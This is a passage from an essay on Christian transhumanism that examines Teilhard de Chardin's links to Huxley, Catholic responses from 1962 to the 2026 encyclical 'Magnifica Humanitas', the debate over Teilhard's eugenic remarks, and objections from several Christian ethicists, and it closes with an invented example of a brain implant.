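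Huxley used "transhumanism" in a 1951 lecture and made it famous with a 1957 essay. The Oxford English Dictionary dates the noun from 1957. Many writers date his first use to 1927. Dard and Moatti, like Harrison and Wolyniak, attribute this to confusion between two editions of his book *Religion without Revelation*, since the word appears only in the revised 1957 edition.

The Christian Transhumanist Association's *Christian History Of Transhumanism* states that Teilhard "strongly influences" Huxley, and there is circumstantial evidence for this. The two men were friends, and the dates fit, since Teilhard's use came two years before Huxley's lecture. Huxley's essay, as quoted in the Association's *Julian Huxley*, also predicts an existence as different from ours as ours is from that of "Pekin man", the fossil Teilhard had helped to discover. But a biologist writing in 1957 could have chosen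 that comparison without any help.

Other evidence suggests that Huxley influenced Teilhard. In his introduction to *The Phenomenon of Man*, Huxley compared Teilhard's project with his own attempts to join humanism to evolution, which he had begun before the First World War and published in 1941. Teilhard also openly borrowed one of the book's best-known phrases, that humanity is evolution become conscious of itself, from Huxley. It is also doubtful that Huxley got the word from the democracy essay. Dard and Moatti cite the essay from a collection published in 1959, so unless it had appeared earlier, Huxley would have had to see a manuscript or hear the term in conversation.

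The word may also have travelled through Coutrot, a close friend of Julian's brother, the novelist Aldous Huxley. Coutrot knew Teilhard's work, and after a public reading of it in 1938 he said that its parallels with his own had marked him deeply. The word could have passed from Coutrot to Aldous to Julian, or in the reverse order, and Dard and Moatti doubt that anyone will be able to settle the matter. Teilhard and Julian Huxley probably influenced each other's ideas, but it is only possible that Huxley took the word from Teilhard.

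The later part of Redding's line of descent is also weak. Critical Posthumanism, a website on the history of these ideas, dates the modern movement to the Extropians around More in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Cabinet (2017), an American magazine, notes that Kurzweil never mentions Teilhard in the six hundred pages of *The Singularity Is Near*. It infers that Kurzweil must have known of him because technology writers mentioned him so often in the 1990s. But Kurzweil's silence is poor evidence that he drew on Teilhard. Tipler is a much clearer case, because he adopted Teilhard's idea and said so.

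### Has the Church embraced him?

The Holy Office, the Vatican department responsible for doctrine, issued a formal warning about Teilhard's books in 1962, seven years after his death. It did not judge his science, but said the books contained "ambiguities and indeed even serious errors" that offend Catholic doctrine. It urged bishops, religious superiors and the heads of seminaries and universities to protect people's minds, especially those of the young, from Teilhard and his followers. It did not put the books on its Index of Forbidden Books, so Catholics remained free to read them.

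In November 2017, the Vatican's culture council asked Pope Francis to lift the warning, but he died in April 2025 without doing so. The formal warning therefore counts against Redding's claim that the Church has "clearly—if quietly—embraced" Teilhard's thinking, although popes have plainly become friendlier to it.

The warmest praise came from Benedict XVI, at an evening service in Aosta cathedral in July 2009. Commenting on St Paul's idea that the world itself will become a form of worship, he said that Teilhard had shared this great vision of "a true cosmic liturgy, where the cosmos becomes a living host". The host is the bread that Catholics believe becomes the body of Christ at Mass. Benedict concluded that priests should help to transform the world in adoration of God. Praising this image of worship does not commit the Church to Teilhard's account of evolution.

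Redding's other example from Benedict, the Mass as an anticipation of the complete noosphere, probably comes from *The Spirit of the Liturgy*, which Benedict published in 2000 as Cardinal Joseph Ratzinger. The passage is a cardinal's sympathetic summary of Teilhard's view of the Mass and has much less authority than a papal definition.

Francis referred to Teilhard in a footnote to *Laudato Si'*, his 2015 encyclical on the environment, attached to a paragraph about the universe reaching its fulfilment in God. In the note, he acknowledges Teilhard's contribution and lists remarks about him by Paul VI, John Paul II and Benedict. Francis went further in a message to the Pontifical Academy for Life on 3 March 2025, where he called Teilhard's attempt at a serious dialogue with the sciences daring and inspiring, but also partial and unfinished.

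None of these papal remarks addresses Teilhard's proposals for altering human beings, which are what a defence of enhancement needs. Outside the Vatican, the old unease about him persists. *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Teilhard de Chardin*, the Christian magazine Plough's review of a recent documentary about him, still treats the tension between his science and his use of it in doctrine as a defining feature of his life.

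### Eugenics and the direction of heredity

Teilhard called for "a nobly human form of eugenics" in his programme for future research. He had argued that science should make human beings its chief object of study, beginning with the health and strength of the body. He wrote that people had let their race develop at random and had not asked what medical and moral factors should replace natural selection once they suppressed it. He remarked that humanity, "so full of misshapen subjects", might be ashamed beside insect societies in which not one individual in a hundred thousand lacks an antenna. He added at once that the human path leads towards suppleness and freedom rather than such geometrical perfection, but he thought humanity could still learn from the insects' example.

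Teilhard then extended the idea from individuals to society. He wanted planning to cover the distribution of the world's resources, migration into empty regions, and "the physiology of nations and races". He expressed a general wish to reconcile what is free with what is planned, but did not say who would decide or whether anyone could refuse.

John Slattery, a Catholic theologian, cited this passage alongside others in articles published in 2017 and 2018. He argued that Teilhard held racist and eugenic views from the 1920s until his death, and that these views helped support his theology of the cosmos. His examples include a 1929 letter in which Teilhard attributes the supposed inferiority of the Chinese to race, and a 1937 essay in which he asks how far the advancing part of humanity should tolerate ethnic groups that make no progress.

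John Haught answered Slattery in the Catholic magazine *Commonweal* in 2019, accusing him of collecting a few offensive remarks while ignoring the principles that hold Teilhard's thought together, above all that God creates by uniting and that union differentiates. Other admirers of Teilhard have also argued that the remarks, however bad, do not define his work.

*The Phenomenon of Man* supports Haught on race. In it, Teilhard called for the elimination of "racial heresies", said that humanity has no evolutionary future except in the association of everyone with everyone else, and described racial egoism as a fatal mistake. In another essay he wrote that each person is a centre of incommunicable value who lives for himself as well as for others. Someone who consistently held these principles could not rank peoples by their usefulness to evolution, so the remarks Slattery found contradict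 his system.

Teilhard's eugenics is harder to separate from the argument, because it grows out of the idea that human beings can now guide evolution, which is central to his thought and to Steinhart's reading of him. A defender can reply that respect for persons limits what anyone may do in the name of evolution, but Teilhard did not say this when he wrote about eugenics, where it was needed.

The dispute hardly matters for many uses of Teilhard. Benedict could borrow the cosmic liturgy, and Delio can contrast the ultra-human with the enhanced individual, without relying on what Teilhard wrote about heredity. It matters for a defence of enhancement such as Steinhart's, which depends on the passages that favour altering bodies and brains. Those passages also favour eugenics, or appear close to ones that do. Critics already link transhumanism to eugenics. A writer for the Christian magazine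 Seen & Unseen argues that transhumanism is "just eugenics in a new guise", and points to Huxley, a leading figure at a London meeting of 1962 on the future of the species. This shared history does not prove that a present-day treatment is wrong, but an advocate who names Teilhard as a forerunner can expect that criticism.

Transhumanists usually reply that they leave enhancement to individual choice. Critical Posthumanism describes this "morphological freedom" as a way of avoiding awkward questions about whose idea of improvement prevails and who benefits. Such freedom does protect people against compulsion, but the idea cannot come from Teilhard, who thought it a mistake to leave the shape of society to "the automatic play of individual urges and whims".

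He also expected less from bodily change than Steinhart's quotations suggest. After listing what hormones and genetics might achieve, he saluted those who hoped for such changes, but told them that however well science remodelled human beings, the problem of uniting them would remain. He wrote later in the book that bodies "no longer need to" change and that the individual brain may already have reached its organic limits. In his essay on "super-humanity", he more bluntly advised readers to look for it in people joined more closely together, not in "anatomically super-cerebralised individuals".

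## What do other Christian ethicists object, and what are the replies?

Many Christian critics object to transhumanism without discussing Teilhard, so their objections don't depend on whether Redding read him correctly. Russell Moore, a former head of the Southern Baptist Convention's ethics commission, sees a contradiction between Christianity and transhumanism. *Transhumanism: Christian Destiny or Distraction?* (Winyard 2020) makes a fuller case against combining them. David Winyard is a retired engineer who worked for the US Navy and later wrote a doctoral dissertation on Christianity and transhumanism. He quotes Max More, an atheist, who thought that a fundamentalist Christian transhumanist would have to be deeply confused.

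### Can technology save anyone?

Winyard accepts much of what the Association believes about technology. He thinks the commandments to love God and neighbour justify science, which reveals God's greatness, and technology, which relieves other people's pain. He also accepts that transhumanists want things Christianity promises, including an end to suffering and death, but he objects to their means. He holds that death is a consequence of sin, which a cure for ageing would leave untouched, and that endless life apart from God would strongly resemble hell. In his view, people need God to forgive them and change their hearts, which technology cannot do. Winyard is willing to call the risen body of Jesus "enhanced", but he regards the enhancement as a miracle.

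Redding's answer, which also appears in the founders' statements, is that Christians take part in God's work and do not replace it. This resolves the supposed contradiction for medicine, since a doctor who cures malaria is not competing with God. Winyard would agree. The answer is less useful to anyone who expects technology to bring salvation. Steinhart assigns the resurrection of the dead to an advanced civilisation, and Redding's own essay makes the Singularity the goal of history, so Moore's objection applies to both.

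Winyard goes further and condemns the attempt to overthrow all physical and moral limits as a rejection of boundaries that God has set. This is harder to defend, because engineers and surgeons routinely overcome physical limits, and he offers no rule for telling a limit that God wants kept from one that medicine may remove.

Winyard finds nothing in the first four articles of the Affirmation that ordinary Christians don't already believe. He recalls working for years to improve the world in small ways without ever hearing the word "transhumanist", and adds that almost everyone is a transhumanist by the definition in the Association's FAQ. The remaining article, article 5, expresses the hope of becoming "more human" through technology and discipleship, but no member he asked could explain the phrase. Winyard considers two meanings. People may have become less human in the Fall, humanity's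 first disobedience to God, in which case repentance and the Holy Spirit restore them and technology plays no part. Or becoming more human may mean acquiring new abilities, which Christians have been doing for centuries without a special name for it.

The Association has since reworded the article, but the new text does not make clear which meaning its members intend. Members could say that hunger, illness and exhausting work keep people from living as God intended, and that technology can remove these obstacles. This is a sensible reading of article 5, but it supports healing and labour-saving much better than it supports enhancement.

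Winyard also complains that the Association has no statement of faith and that sin is almost absent from its theology. He says many members are Mormons, whose beliefs about God conflict with the historic creeds, but he gives no figures. Individual members can supply what is missing, as Strom did in his confession. But because the shared Affirmation leaves out sin, it gives members little reason to ask who controls the upgrades, a question that will worry anyone who expects people to remain sinful after every upgrade.

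The Association's list of founding members includes a David Winyard, who may be the critic of the same name. The subject of the critic's dissertation, finished in 2016, makes this plausible, but his article does not mention that he was ever a member.

### Intelligence, love and the image of God

Ted Peters, a Lutheran theologian who gives a fair account of the Association, raised a different objection in 2022. He argued that even if engineers build a superintelligence, greater intelligence will not bring holiness or love.

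The objection has little force against the Affirmation or Teilhard, since both put love ahead of intelligence. It is much stronger against Ledford's case for a rapid ascent to superintelligence and against Redding's essay, whose readers have to assume that the awakened network will be good.

A similar difficulty arises for Christians who connect the image of God with reason. In *Transhumanism and Catholic Social Teaching*, Graham Jenkins (2025) follows the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas in placing the image in the rational mind, and combines this with Teilhard's account of rising consciousness. He argues that our ancestors became more human as their brains became more capable of abstract thought. If Teilhard is right, this process is still going on, and humans are coming to bear God's image more fully. Jenkins discusses a possible next step, a digital frontal cortex joined to the natural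 one, which transhumanists expect to increase human reasoning enormously.

Jenkins knows that this view of the image of God has a bad history. Critics, including Hans Reinders, have pointed out that it lets people treat those with intellectual disabilities as less than human. Reinders bases human worth on God's unconditional friendship. Jenkins replies that the human genome is what counts, because it prefigures a brain with a modern frontal cortex even where that brain develops differently. He concludes that every living human bears the image equally, and he applies degrees of humanity only to ancestral species.

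This protects everyone alive today, but it leaves a problem about the digital cortex, an implant that does not alter anyone's genome. If the genome alone determines how fully a person bears God's image, someone with the implant bears it exactly as much as before, and the enhancement has no religious value. If the extra reasoning does add to the image, people without the implant bear less of it, and Reinders's worry applies again. Peters's distinction suggests an answer. A Christian who thinks people resemble God chiefly by being holy and loving has no reason to expect a faster brain to make them more like God.

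### Human limits and the weak

The Vatican published two long treatments of the subject in the first half of 2026. The International Theological Commission, a body of theologians that advises the Vatican's doctrinal office, published *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026) in March. Leo XIV's encyclical on AI, *Magnifica Humanitas*, followed on 25 May. According to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), the pope had signed it on 15 May, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on the condition of industrial workers.

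The commission considers the wish to surpass oneself part of human nature. It accepts an openness to what lies beyond that nature, but objects to a desire to replace or suppress the human. To describe the openness it accepts, the commission draws on Dante's *trasumanar*, and it does not name Teilhard in the main text of that discussion. It also quotes Pope Francis, who wrote that "we become fully human when we become more than human", meaning that God brings people beyond themselves. Transhumanism relies on people to raise themselves, whereas the commission holds that union with God comes by grace and that no technique can produce it.

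On enhancement the commission gives a criterion rather than a ban, asking for a balance between what is technically possible and what is "humanly sensible". It welcomes better diagnosis and treatment. Its four main criticisms concern the outlook behind enhancement:

- Transhumanists begin from resentment of the human condition, and especially of the body.
- They pursue an individual and elitist perfection that can make ordinary people look superfluous.
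- Their plans could divide humanity into a superior, equipped class and a primitive remainder, with no clear account of who decides.
- They tend to see religion as an obstacle to research.

The last of these plainly does not fit the Association, and the second does not fit Delio, who rejects individual perfection herself. But Delio prefers critical posthumanists to transhumanists, so she has to answer the commission's separate charge against posthumanism. The commission describes posthumanism as a view that dissolves the boundary between humans and machines, and calls it a form of escapism that devalues the human. It also thinks the whole debate may distract people from more urgent suffering, and that society should worry less about designing a transhuman and more about giving families the means to welcome children.

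Leo addresses transhumanism and posthumanism in paragraphs 115–128 of the encyclical's 245. He describes them as an archipelago of ideas rather than a single doctrine, and focuses on their extremes, warning that people who come to see the human condition as an obstacle may conclude that some lives are worth less than others. They may then justify "necessary sacrifices" for the good of the species, which the most vulnerable will bear. Leo rejects the idea of a human-machine hybrid entering a new stage of evolution. He argues that people learn love and openness to God through their limits, and that Christians have always understood self-transcendence as fulfilment in love.

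Disliking a limit does not necessarily lead to despising people who have it. A doctor can hate blindness and respect blind patients. The danger of contempt grows when the aim changes from helping a particular patient to improving the species, as it did in Teilhard's call for eugenics. On this point, the pope's warning applies to Teilhard as well as to his transhumanist admirers.

The National Catholic Bioethics Center's *Bioethical Insights in Magnifica Humanitas* highlights Leo's demand that AI be "disarmed", by which he means freeing it from monopoly control and opening it to public debate. Leo is not asking people to give up technology, but Ledford's proposal to hurry towards a single superintelligence would do the opposite of what he demands.

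### Two replies to the pope

The Association answered in *On the Magnificence of Humanity* (2026), a respectful essay that mostly agrees with the pope and does not mention Teilhard. The author calls the development of AI increasingly reckless, compares its possible uses to nuclear power and nuclear weapons, and says that moral growth must keep pace with technical growth. The author also accepts that extreme transhumanism can dehumanise people, and asks for good-faith dialogue about the rest.

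The author disagrees only near the end, describing Christian humanism as a Renaissance philosophy that may lack the tools for a digital age. Christian transhumanism is supposed to have these tools, but the author names none. The description is also unfair to the Vatican's version of humanism, which the commission develops largely from a 1965 document.

The author hopes that humanity will become "more than human" through faith, hope and love. A reader asked whether "more fully human" would be better, since "more than human" might suggest that God's creation of humans was not enough. Francis's words show that a Catholic can safely use "more than human", as long as God is the one who raises people to that state. But if faith, hope and love make people more than human, the Association still faces Winyard's difficulty of explaining what technology contributes.

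The Center for Christogenesis published Delio's bolder reply in June, and the National Catholic Reporter ran a lightly edited version. She focuses on Leo's statement that the duty of people in the age of AI is "to remain profoundly human". She argues that to remain is to defend something already finished, whereas Teilhard saw humanity as still coming into being. She would replace "remain" with "become". Leo asks how people can use technology while staying human, but Delio thinks they should ask what they are becoming through it and whether that leads to greater love.

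She praises much of the encyclical, including its defence of human limits as the place where people learn to love. But she objects that Leo turns those limits into a boundary that humanity must never cross. She points out that humans exist only because an earlier form of life surpassed itself.

Delio traces the disagreement to different ideas of God. In her reading, Leo's God acts on people from outside. She prefers the theologian Paul Tillich's God, the ground of being in which everyone shares, and the psychologist Carl Jung's belief that the image of God lies deep in the psyche. From this she argues that people turn to chatbots for advice, companionship and even love because the Church taught them to look for God outside themselves, and they now project onto machines what they should have found within. She offers no evidence that believers in a transcendent God are especially drawn to chatbots,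 and loneliness is a simpler explanation.

Delio's argument from evolution is more serious but also has a gap. Humans evolved from earlier creatures, which shows that species change but not that the next change will be good. Delio acknowledges that evolution can wither and that Teilhard saw how convergence could end in totalitarianism. Yet she writes that to fear the new threshold is "to fear where Christ is already drawing us". People who fear it may doubt that this threshold leads to Christ.

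She also makes Leo's view more static than it is. He writes that human beings are "not confined by the boundaries of their own nature", which does not suggest a finished essence. William Eidle, commenting on Delio's essay, noted that in paragraph 233 the pope describes people as cooperating with Christ in the work of creation. Eidle admired the essay but thought parts of the encyclical almost anticipated Teilhard. Leo and Delio both expect humanity to go beyond its present state. Leo attributes this to God's gift, while Delio calls grace the "interior direction" of evolution. Teilhard supports her less clearly on this point than she suggests, since he wrote that the intimacy with God promised by Christianity is higher than anything nature can claim.

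The two replies also differ in how much they rely on Teilhard. The Association makes only modest claims for evolution, so it can accept most of the encyclical. Delio needs Teilhard's belief that evolution converges on Christ, because without it the next stage would look like a risk rather than an invitation.

### Justice and the price of enhancement

Jenkins begins with a view closer to Delio's but reaches a conclusion closer to the pope's. Teilhard's cosmology makes Jenkins open to technological change in human beings, and he notes that medicine has already transformed what people regard as a normal life. He judges transhumanism by five principles of Catholic social teaching: natural law, human dignity, human flourishing, the common good and care for creation. He thinks some transhumanist goals could be good for people, but he sees three serious dangers. Transhumanists may reduce persons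 to their functions, enhancement may widen existing inequalities, and unchecked technical power may damage the natural world. He concludes that technology must remain subordinate to everyone's dignity and to the common good.

Transhumanists often answer the point about inequality by saying that new technology starts expensive and becomes cheap, as mobile phones did. That may be true of many devices, but a head start can matter when a device helps its owner earn more and buy the next one. Jenkins also doubts that societies will share such benefits willingly, citing the "vaccine nationalism" of the Covid-19 pandemic, when governments put their own interests ahead of global health.

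An invented example shows how these criteria differ. Suppose a company sells healthy people a brain implant that gives them perfect recall, but only the rich can afford it. Redding's essay on Teilhard contains no objection to the implant, since it increases intelligence and the essay sets no condition about access. As a member of the Association, however, Redding also accepts the command to love one's neighbour and opposes lifting up some people at the expense of others. He would therefore have reason to object to the way the company sells the implant, because rich students who had it would take university places from poorer ones.

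Jenkins's principles would count against the sale for the same reason, and under them the materials and energy the device consumes would also matter. Delio would look first at why people buy it. A man who buys perfect recall to outdo his colleagues is perfecting himself alone, while a nurse who uses it to remember what matters to each of her patients may be growing in love. Leo would worry about the people left without it, whom employers might begin to regard as defective.

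Suppose the company gives the implant to everyone who wants it. This largely removes the objection about inequality, which is Redding's main reason to refuse and much of Jenkins's. Delio's question about love remains, and so does the pope's about limits, because forgetting may be one of the weaknesses through which people learn to live together. A couple who could replay every quarrel word for word might find it harder to forgive each other. The International Theological Commission would also doubt that the device improves memory in the full sense. It distinguishes storing data, which computers do, from remembering, in which a person brings the past into the present and gives it meaning.

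If the user has dementia, the implant restores an ability lost to disease, and all four would have good reason to welcome it. The high price would then be a more serious wrong, because the rich would be buying relief from an illness that the poor also suffer.
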